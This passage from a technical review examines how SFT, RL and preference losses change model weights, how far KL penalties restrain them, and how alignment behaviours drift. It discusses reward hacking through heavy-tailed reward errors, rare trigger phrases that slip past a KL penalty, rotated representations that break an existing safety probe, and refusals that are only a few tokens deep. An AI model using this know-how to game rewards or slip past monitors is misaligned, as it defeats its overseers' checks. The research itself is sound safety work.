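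It isn't clear why Self-SFT did so much worse. Its first epoch used the same kind of data as the first round of Iterative-SFT, so the methods differ only afterwards. By the second epoch, Self-SFT's samples are out of date because the model has changed. Self-SFT also trains on the same answers twice, and this repetition may itself do harm. Iterative-SFT avoids both problems, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

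Several papers also change the data and keep the SFT loss. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) rewrites a fixed training set to match the model's own distribution, which reduced forgetting on general reasoning benchmarks compared with ordinary SFT. It also warns that self-distilled text can look natural to a person and still be unlikely under the model. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) uses sampling to make off-policy data more on-policy.

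How far the data are from the model also depends on the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. After SFT, the Qwen model beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training domain. The two students differ in other ways, so the match with the teacher may not fully explain the result. But the SFT loss alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

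### A few tokens and a high learning rate

If unfamiliar text causes forgetting, the damage may come from a small share of its tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared SFT data with the model's own samples, token by token. In its own samples, the model was either confident in the token that appeared or uncertain. The SFT data also contained many "confident conflicts", where the model gave high probability to a different token. Removing the loss on tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy (the model's uncertainty) nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

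This fits the gradient of the imitation loss, which pushes hardest on unlikely targets. If the model was uncertain, the downward push spreads over many competing tokens, but if it was confident in a different token, almost all of the push falls on that token, which is a good prediction in many other contexts.

We can describe a token mask as a change to the data, because it removes some tokens, or to the loss, because it sets their weights to zero. DFT similarly reduces the influence of unlikely targets without changing the text, by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model assigns to that token. Developers can therefore focus on which tokens receive large weights, since changes to either the loss or the data can alter those weights.

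Learning rate also affects how much SFT forgets. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate for Self-SFT from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, the models forgot less, but they didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten epochs instead of two. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that mild SFT taught a new ability efficiently, while aggressive SFT damaged unrelated abilities and even the target task. A comparison at a single learning rate can therefore make SFT look better or worse than it would at another rate. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) keeps the data off-policy but limits the KL of each round by training towards a series of intermediate targets.

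### Which weights change?

RL also seemed to change far fewer of a model's weights than SFT did. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after fine-tuning and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than $10^{-5}$. After RL, in which they include DPO, 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15% after SFT. The weights that RL changed were spread almost evenly over the layers. When the researchers repeated two of the RL runs and trained only those weights, they got nearly the same models.

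This looks like a difference between losses until we also sort the models by their data:

| Loss | Data close to the model's distribution | Data far from it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 91.2% unchanged after one round of rejection sampling, 69.4% after repeated rounds | 6.8% unchanged |
| DPO | 81.4% unchanged | 6.8% and 7.7% unchanged |

SFT on the model's own correct answers left about nine in ten weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only 7.7% unchanged in Zephyr-7B-beta (the paper's text gives 6.8%, but the difference is unimportant). Text also counts as familiar if the model had already gone through SFT on it before DPO. A KL penalty made little difference, since GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with a penalty and gradient clipping, and 68.8% without them.

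So sparse updates are not a distinguishing feature of RL or preference losses. The models in the table come from different developers and differ in size, learning rate and training length, which Mukherjee and colleagues list as a limitation. But the differences between the columns are so large, and so similar for both losses, that the data are the most likely cause.

The word "unchanged" is also misleading. These models store weights in *bfloat16*, a format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than half that. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in the more precise float32 format, their models performed identically but the sparsity was gone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, removed most of it by raising the learning rate. Sparsity in these studies therefore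 mostly means that many weights moved too little to register in bfloat16.

A sparse update doesn't guarantee little forgetting either. Self-SFT is a single round of rejection sampling, and it caused severe forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The same recipe left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one model. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and learning rates differed, but they show that we can't infer sparsity and forgetting from each other.

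### Does RL avoid the most important directions?

Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on where in the weight matrices the changes occur. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part reads the input along direction $v_i$ and writes to the output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the *principal* directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that SFT changes these directions and that RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly avoids them, for three reasons:

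- **KL anchor:** Each on-policy step changes the model's outputs only a little, even without an explicit penalty, which limits how far the weights can move.
- **Model geometry:** Pretraining has made some directions in the weights much more sensitive than others, and the small steps go mostly into the less sensitive ones.
- **Numerical precision:** Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so the preference for certain weights looks like sparsity.

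The paper gives several kinds of evidence. RL rotated the principal directions less than SFT did, including in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with similar math scores. Five RL runs started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and the weights they changed overlapped more than expected by chance. Principal weights are those that are large when the matrix is reconstructed from its principal directions alone, and RL changed fewer of them than expected by chance. Training only the principal half of the weights slowed RL down, while training mainly the other weights worked nearly as well as training all of them.

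The first step of this account doesn't separate RL from SFT as cleanly as its name suggests. The theorem that limits rotation bounds the sine of the largest angle by $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2/\gamma_k$, where $\Delta W$ is the update and $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the last singular value included and the next. This bound applies to any small update, whatever loss produced it. Zhu and colleagues also found the RL pattern in models trained with DPO and SimPO, which don't sample from the current model at each step. An explanation based on on-policy steps can't fully account for those models, but one based on small updates might.

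Rounding could also create some of RL's apparent avoidance of principal weights. Principal weights tend to be large, and bfloat16 is coarser for large numbers. Neighbouring values are 0.000015 apart near 0.002 and eight times as far apart near 0.02. If training moved every weight by the same small amount, we would see more changes among small weights than among principal ones. When Zhu and colleagues excluded principal weights that were originally small, the overlap with RL's changes fell further, which rounding would also cause.

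To test whether the geometry causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights of two layers in a way that left the model's function unchanged, then ran RL again. In those layers, the overlap between the positions changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run dropped to chance. This confirms that the positions depend on how the starting weights are arranged. But rotation mixes the entries of a matrix, so a given position no longer refers to the same weight, and we should expect a similar drop under SFT. They didn't run the SFT control.

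### What happens when RL follows SFT?

Qi, Tang and Zhu (*GRRR*, 2026) compared the weights of models from 12 training pipelines, most of which ran SFT before RL. They expressed each update in the coordinates of the original matrix's SVD, as $P = U_0^\top\,\Delta W\,V_0$, where the columns of $U_0$ and $V_0$ are the output and input directions. The diagonal entries of $P$ change the strength of existing connections between inputs and outputs. The off-diagonal entries, which they call rotation, connect existing inputs to different outputs. Removing the diagonal part left math scores within 4.3 points of the full model's in 24 of the 25 cases where training had helped.

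The RL updates were much smaller than the SFT updates before them, at 0.004 to 0.17 times the size of the total change. Their rotations were nearly perpendicular to SFT's. Random directions in such large spaces are also nearly perpendicular, so Qi and colleagues compared each angle with the one expected by chance. In six of 12 comparisons, the rotations were slightly more opposed than chance predicts. In three they were slightly more aligned, and in the other three they were indistinguishable from chance.

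So RL mostly moved in directions that SFT hadn't used, and in half the cases it also undid a little of what SFT had done. The slight reversal fits an earlier behavioural result. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and tested them with changed card values. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy on the changed game peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT, and recovered to 15.4% after RL. Neither study shows that the RL loss is responsible for either effect, because a second round of SFT on different data might also be nearly perpendicular to the first and might restore some lost accuracy.

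The direction of an update is also easy to confuse with its path over time. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that each weight matrix moves along an almost straight line during RL. They matched two models' final accuracy in mathematics by extending the line from the first 15% of training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update to a matrix has nearly full rank, so it affects almost all input and output directions. These findings are compatible because a matrix can move along a straight line even when its update has nearly full rank. Without an SFT run for comparison, we don't know whether the straight path is specific to RL.

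Qi and colleagues conclude that the name of the algorithm explains little and that data and compute matter more. Their strongest evidence is a pair of models trained from the same starting point, one with SFT and one with RL, whose updates were nearly identical in direction and size. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found large differences between SFT and RL in what appears to be a pair from the same project.

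The two papers' results probably conflict because the papers assume different starting models for UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, the RL model they both list. Zhu and colleagues give the starting model as Qwen3-14B-Base, while Qi and colleagues give it as Qwen3-14B. If Zhu and colleagues are right, the updates Qi and colleagues computed for SFT and RL both include the entire difference between Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-14B. That shared difference could easily be larger than the changes from either method, which would make the two updates look nearly identical. Recomputing both updates from the correct starting model would settle this quickly.

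## What does a KL penalty hold in place?

A KL penalty depends only on the model's outputs for the prompts and responses in the training run, so it can protect internal features only indirectly.

Lambert writes that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use a KL penalty in 2026, usually with the instruction-tuned model as the reference. Developers add it because reward models are imperfect, and a model that optimizes too hard for an imperfect reward may start to repeat itself, switch languages or write nonsense.

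### Zero KL with every feature moved

Two networks can have a KL of exactly zero and still differ internally, as in Kornblith's pair. Suppose a hidden state at the last layer is (3, 1) and a token's output embedding is (1, 0), so the token's logit is 3. If we apply the same 90° rotation to every hidden state at that layer and every output embedding, the hidden state becomes (−1, 3), the embedding becomes (0, 1), and the logit is still 3. The same holds for every token and every prompt, so the outputs don't change. But every feature direction at that layer has turned by 90°, and a probe that reads the first coordinate now gives this state a score of −1 instead of 3.

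A KL of exactly zero limits the damage at the last layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) restates a theorem about two models that give the same next-token probabilities on every input. If the hidden states and output embeddings span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's last hidden states into the other's. A retrained linear probe would then work as well as the original, because its weights can compensate for the map. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers.

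Nielsen and colleagues show that the KL between two models can shrink towards zero while no linear map comes close to relating their hidden states. In two dimensions, for example, the first model's output embeddings could lie around a circle, with each hidden state near the embedding of its most likely token. The second model swaps the positions of some tokens, along with the hidden states that go with them. Lengthening all the embeddings makes both models almost certain of the same token on each input. The models still differ in the relative probabilities of the unlikely tokens, but the KL approaches zero because it gives those tokens hardly any weight. Nielsen and colleagues found similar differences between the hidden states of some image classifiers that performed about equally well.

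### Why features mostly stay put

These constructions show which models a low KL allows, but fine-tuning starts at the reference model rather than picking at random from all of them. Rotating the whole space doesn't raise the KL, but it doesn't lower the loss either, so no gradient pushes the weights that way. Features move mainly because of the task loss, and the penalty resists the part of that movement that changes outputs.

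This resistance is very uneven. If a small shift in the last hidden state changes the logits by $\Delta z$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

where the variance is over tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Take the earlier example, in which A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and embeddings of (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Moving the hidden state by $\varepsilon$ along the first coordinate costs $0.48\varepsilon^2$. Moving it equally far along the second costs only $0.045\varepsilon^2$, because only C's logit changes and C is unlikely. A third coordinate that no embedding used could change for free.

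A refusal feature probably has little effect on the answer to a maths problem, so a penalty computed on maths prompts gives it little direct protection. The penalty may still protect the feature indirectly, because the same weights are used for many tasks and limiting their movement on one limits side effects on others. The finding that KL on a new task roughly predicts forgetting on old ones suggests this happens. But the connection is loose. In the circuit study described earlier, the RL model had the larger KL and still kept more of the original circuit.

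### Alignment drift with and without a penalty

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming problems, using either SFT on reference solutions or GRPO. They then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), power-seeking and instruction following.

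Averaging the results over the two training tasks gave 60 comparisons with the original models for each method. The mean absolute change was 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after GRPO. With a margin of 5 points, a statistical test classed 18 of the SFT results as shifted, 32 as equivalent to the original and 10 as undecided. For GRPO, it classed three as shifted and 47 as equivalent. All three shifts were in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more.

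SFT's changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, and the largest were in safety and controllability. Stopping early wouldn't have prevented all of them, because Qwen2.5-3B, trained on mathematics, had already lost 7.4 points on instruction following at the first checkpoint. That loss grew to 11.8 points by the last. Sycophancy partly recovered later in training while the hidden states kept moving away from the original ones, so a recovery in behaviour doesn't mean the internal state has recovered too.

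Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the SFT loss for two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They computed it over the full vocabulary at each token position. The results below cover 112 finer-grained comparisons:

| KL coefficient | Mean absolute drift (points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
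| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

A penalty on maths and code outputs therefore reduced changes in unrelated behaviour, but only the largest coefficient reduced them by much. The example with A, B and C suggests why. With SFT on C and a coefficient of 0.05 or 0.1, the loss is lowest when C's probability is above 0.999, almost where plain SFT would end. With a coefficient of 0.5, the loss is lowest when C's probability is 0.68. The strong penalty may also limit learning of the new task, so lower drift alone doesn't show a better trade-off.

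The penalty also reduces good changes along with bad ones. Plain SFT had moved 28 of the 60 results in the desired direction and 30 in the other, and both kinds of change shrank as the coefficient rose. A developer who wants to keep an improvement and remove a side effect would need a more selective method.

The penalty is a poor explanation for GRPO's low drift. Its coefficient was 0.005, a tenth of the smallest value in the SFT sweep. Coefficients aren't directly comparable across losses, but Chen and colleagues had also found that GRPO usually forgot little without any penalty. Other differences in training may also have limited drift. GRPO trained on the model's own responses, and its learning rate was a quarter to a half of SFT's peak rate. Multiplying learning rate by number of steps suggests that SFT could move the weights about five times as far on mathematics and twice as far on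 code. Each run also used a single random seed.

### What happened to the concept directions

Elcock and colleagues collected pairs of texts with opposite behaviour for seven concepts. For each concept, they averaged each group's hidden states at a layer that separated the groups well, then measured the distance between the two averages. They divided this distance by its value in the original model, so a ratio below 1 means the groups have moved closer together.

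SFT brought the groups closer for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while GRPO left most distances nearly unchanged. The KL penalty partly reversed SFT's effect. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and rose to 0.92 with larger coefficients.

Changes in distance also correlated with changes in behaviour across checkpoints. The correlations were 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems, 0.65 for corrigibility, 0.69 for stereotypes, 0.81 for both refusal and self-awareness, −0.78 for sycophancy and −0.95 for power-seeking. The negative signs could arise because the behavioural score runs the opposite way, as Elcock and colleagues suggest. They also suggest that the extracted direction may represent the absence of a behaviour, but that can't explain the signs, because the distance between two averages is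 the same whichever group comes first.

The correlations probably overstate how closely each concept is tied to its behaviour. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, and many distances and behaviours change together as SFT continues. Correlating the refusal distance with an unrelated behaviour, such as stereotyping, would show how specific the relationship is.

More importantly for a team with a monitor, the ratio can't detect a change of direction. In the construction with rotated hidden states, the distance between any two averages stays the same, so the ratio is exactly 1, but the old probe fails. The results suggest that a KL penalty helps keep aligned and misaligned text apart, but they don't show that it keeps an existing probe working.

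### A target for outputs

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the objective's optimum, the reference model tilted by $e^{r/\beta}$, has the form of a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, and the reward is evidence about which responses are good. The reward counts as stronger evidence when $\beta$ is smaller. Training fits the model to this posterior as closely as it can, which is variational inference.

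This reading separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. The reward may define a bad target, or training may approximate a good one poorly. The reading also shows that developers can reach the target without training. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, they can sample responses from the reference model, accept every C, and accept each A or B with probability $1/e$, or about 37%. The accepted responses follow the distribution 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23, which is exactly the optimum of the penalized objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose underlying model is a black box.

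A system that filters responses this way has the same output distribution as a perfectly trained model, but its features haven't changed. So the objective can't determine what happens inside the model, which depends on the method developers use to approach the target distribution.

Korbak and colleagues go further, arguing that the recipe works because it minimizes the divergence, not because it maximizes reward. They point out that RL without a penalty degenerates, while some non-RL methods that minimize a divergence work well. The first point is much weaker now, since many recipes for verifiable rewards omit the penalty. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$.

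### Diversity at the optimum

They expected the penalty to preserve the variety of the reference model's text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the optimum itself can have very little variety. Dividing the optimal probabilities of two responses removes the normalizing constant:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

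Small differences in reward can therefore produce large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give $\beta = 0.001$ as an example of weak regularization. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.01 higher, it becomes about 22,000 times as probable as the other. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio whatever $\beta$ is, as A and B did earlier, so a correct solution that was 100 times rarer than another remains 100 times rarer.

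*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every response a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but a response with a probability of 1 in 22,000 meets that condition and will almost never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reward term, which the penalty opposes. This is correct for training without a penalty, where the more common of two equally rewarded responses tends to displace the other. At the optimum, the penalty prevents this by keeping the two responses in the same ratio as in the reference model, so it doesn't make rare good answers more common relative to frequent ones.

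GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula to raise the reward of a good but rare response until its target probability equals that of a common good one. If the reference probabilities are 0.003 and 0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$, the rare response needs an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. In their tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, this increased diversity without reducing quality.

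### Rare prompts and extreme rewards

The average KL can stay small even when the policy changes a lot on rare prompts, as in the earlier example of one prompt in a hundred. A penalty in the objective handles this case a little better than a limit on the average, because it trades off reward against KL separately on each prompt. But suppose that some prompts contain a rare trigger phrase, and that raising the probability of one reply to them from 0.001 to 1 adds one unit of reward. The KL on such a prompt is ln 1,000, or 6.9, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is only 0.35, which is less than the reward gained. Changes on prompts outside the training set incur no penalty.

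Rare responses cause a different problem when the reward is sometimes badly wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. They prove that if this reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference model, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL. If usefulness is light-tailed, the extreme rewards come only from the error, and in the limit such a policy is no more useful than the reference model.

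The trick is to produce extremely overrated responses very occasionally. Raising a response's probability from $q$ to a much larger but still small $\alpha$ costs a KL of roughly $\alpha \ln(\alpha/q)$. Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, and that the trained policy exceeds $t$ with probability $10/t$, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward:

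| Reward threshold $t$ | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the policy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.00015 |

The gain stays the same while the KL goes to zero. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a KL of about 10 at any high threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises usefulness without limit.

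They then examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. An adversarial search also failed to find a way to raise the reward from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, by much at low KL. Using the best text it found in 1% of responses would have required a KL of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. So this failure is more a risk for future reward models than an observed problem. The theorem shows that bad policies can also have high reward and low KL, but not that training will find them. Bounded rewards, including the usual 0-or-1 reward for a checked answer, rule out the version of the failure in which reward grows without limit. A model can still exploit a faulty checker, though, because the penalty only discourages it from becoming less like the reference model.

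Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so well. An earlier review, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), similarly cites evidence that a penalty yields more measured reward than stopping training at the same KL, but no more true reward.

### The same penalty, five different gradients

There are several ways to estimate the KL from samples. With $\delta$ as the log-ratio of a sampled token, the three common estimators are

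$$k_1 = \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12\delta^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta + e^{-\delta} - 1$$

The estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the correct KL, and $k_3$ is usually less noisy. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating a correct estimate generally gives the wrong gradient, because automatic differentiation doesn't account for how changing the model also changes which tokens it samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results.

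The differences are easiest to see in what each version adds to the weight of a token, in multiples of $\beta$. Positive numbers make the token more likely. The last column gives the results of Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, who trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics:

| Estimator and place | Token at a tenth of its reference probability | Token at ten times its reference probability | Training |
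|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | +2.3 | −2.3 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | −1 | −1 | Often unstable |
| $k_2$ in the loss | +2.3 | −2.3 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in the loss | +9 | −0.9 | Stable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −6.7 | −1.4 | Partial or complete collapse |

With $k_1$ in the loss, every token's gradient gets the same weight and the average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy near the reference. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty further lowers the probability of a token that has become rarer than under the reference, because $k_3$ is never negative and the code always subtracts it. For a one-token response, one term of the average gradient lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but another raises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, so the training collapse is unsurprising.

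GRPO usually puts $k_3$ in the loss, which, as derived earlier, lowers the KL with its arguments swapped. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. It comes entirely from the term $e^{-\delta} - 1$, which is included to reduce noise in the estimate. Multiplying that term by any constant would leave the estimate correct on average but multiply the strength of the penalty by the same constant.

Shah and colleagues found that using $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than using $k_3$ in the loss. With $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%, so the results don't support a broad claim about generalization. The same $\beta$ also gives penalties of different strengths in the two versions, as the table shows. When the responses came from copies of the model several updates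 old, both versions stabilized otherwise unstable runs.

In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), only $k_2$ trained stably, while $k_3$ in the loss produced gradient spikes. This needn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who computed $k_3$ for each token. Over a whole sequence, $\delta$ can easily reach −20, which makes $e^{-\delta}$ nearly 500 million.

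The evidence is mixed on which order of KL works better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ did better on mathematics than the reverse order, perhaps because the reverse order kept outputs too random. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the opposite, but its anchor was a modified version of the current policy instead of a frozen reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected other divergences as a remedy for falling pass@k.

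Reversing the order of the arguments in the KL divergence weakens the preference for the highest reward. With $\beta = 0.001$ and two responses that each have a reference probability of 0.3, a reward advantage of 0.01 gives odds of about 33 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. But the optimum for the reversed penalty is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so two responses with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio.

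Where the penalty is placed also matters when responses are many tokens long. Suppose three successive tokens have log-ratios of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.4. A penalty in the loss usually treats each token separately, so even a correct token-level gradient penalizes the first token only for its own 0.1. But that token may have led the model into the unusual text that followed. The full gradient of the sequence's KL penalizes it for the sum of all three log-ratios, 2.0. Tang and Munos show that token-level losses omit the contribution of the later tokens.

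## Which parts of a response does the pressure reach?

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the gradient of a loss on the whole response has one term per token. Without clipping, SFT, DPO and GRPO all give the first token of a response the same weight as the hundredth. The terms still differ greatly in size, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus the token's current probability.

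### Why the first words can be enough

Suppose a model without safety training receives a dangerous request, and the target is "I cannot help with that". Conditioned on the words before each one, the model's probabilities for the five words are 0.02, 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98. The pushes on their logits are 0.98, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, so the first two words get 89% of the total.

These two words also have the largest effect on the probability of the whole refusal, which starts at 1%. If training makes only "I" and "cannot" certain, that probability rises to 84%, whereas making only the other three words certain raises it to 1.2%.

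*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that real models had learned to refuse in much this way. On a set of harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the corresponding base model's responses with a short refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to start one.

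They also took 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained model's prediction and the base model's at each token of the answer. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training that changes only the opening is brittle, because a response that doesn't open with a refusal will probably continue much as the base model would.

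Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People don't naturally write examples that begin to comply and then refuse, so the SFT loss has no terms that train a model to refuse after a compliant beginning. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse from the first word rarely samples a compliant beginning, so the reward rarely affects what the model writes after one.

### The autoregressive-consistency theorem

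Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on gradient sizes in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They call a base model *autoregressively consistent* on a data set if, for any small $\varepsilon$, each response has a position $t_c$ after which the model gives every remaining token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. They assume this for both refusals and harmful answers. Taken literally, the definition holds for any finite response, because $t_c$ can lie beyond the end of the response, so the theorem is informative only when $t_c$ is small.

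The proof has five steps:

1. The matrix $A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ describes how the next-token probabilities respond to small changes in the logits. If one token has a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the norm of $A$ is below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so a nearly certain prediction barely responds.
2. Suppose the logits' sensitivity to the weights is at most $C$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights is then below $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.
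3. Dividing by $p$ gives the gradient of $\log p$, so each late token contributes less than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/(1-\varepsilon)$ to the SFT gradient. DPO's gradient is a weighted difference of the same kind of terms, so the bound holds for late tokens in both responses, multiplied by $\beta\sigma(-m)$.
4. A gradient step therefore changes late predictions only slightly, whichever tokens caused the step. They remain nearly certain, with a slightly larger $\varepsilon$.
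5. The argument can then be repeated for every later step. If the learning rate is low enough, late predictions end within a chosen distance of the base model's.

The bound in the first step is looser than it needs to be. $A$ has no negative eigenvalues, so its norm can't exceed its trace, which is below $2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this gives 0.02 instead of 0.14.

The fourth step matters most for SFT on refusals. The data contain no harmful answers, but training on refusals could still change how the model continues one, because all predictions share the same weights. The predictions within a harmful answer hardly change if they are already nearly certain. DPO does train on the harmful answer, as the rejected response, but most of the downward push falls on its opening. That push grows as the opening becomes less likely, while the later tokens are pushed down little because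 they are still nearly certain given the tokens before them.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5 rather than nearly 1. They acknowledge that this supports only a "soft" version of their assumption.

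With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound on a late token's contribution is $2C$, which is weaker than the limit of $\sqrt{2}\,C$ that holds for any token. An average probability of 0.5 also means the average push on a late target's logit is 0.5. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal. At that average, its last 320 tokens would have a total push of 160, compared with at most 5 for the first five. Pushes at different positions partly cancel, so these totals don't measure the size of the update, but near-certainty can't be the main reason late tokens matter so little.

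The condition on the learning rate is also very strict. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and late predictions may move by at most 0.1, measured as the length of the change in the probability vector. If $C$ also bounds the sensitivity at early positions, the permitted training can't move any prediction by more than about 0.16. Switching the first token from certain compliance to certain refusal is a change of 1.41. The theorem assumes that the early positions are learned successfully, but its condition seems to allow too little change for that.

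The conclusion would have better support under a different condition, namely that once a refusal has begun, the base model produces each next word about as often as it appears at that point in the training data. The pushes at that position would then average to zero over many examples, however uncertain the word is, so late tokens would add noise but no consistent direction. The same is true of DPO's first step if the base model's continuations match both the preferred and the rejected responses. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this condition.

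Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, had earlier attributed the pattern to position itself. They argue that late tokens depend on longer chains of computation, which weaken the gradient. They also argue that early tokens receive gradient from many terms of the loss because they influence all later predictions. The first argument suits older recurrent networks better than transformers, where the gradient from every position's loss passes back through the same number of layers and attention links distant positions directly. The second is true of early hidden states, but it doesn't follow that the model's early *predictions* will change more.

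The evidence is indirect. The researchers count "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, and treat them as signs of unfinished learning. On harmful prompts they found about 45 of these tokens at the first positions and 35 later on, so by this measure learning would be least finished at the start of the response. But the counts more likely reflect how much the two models differ.

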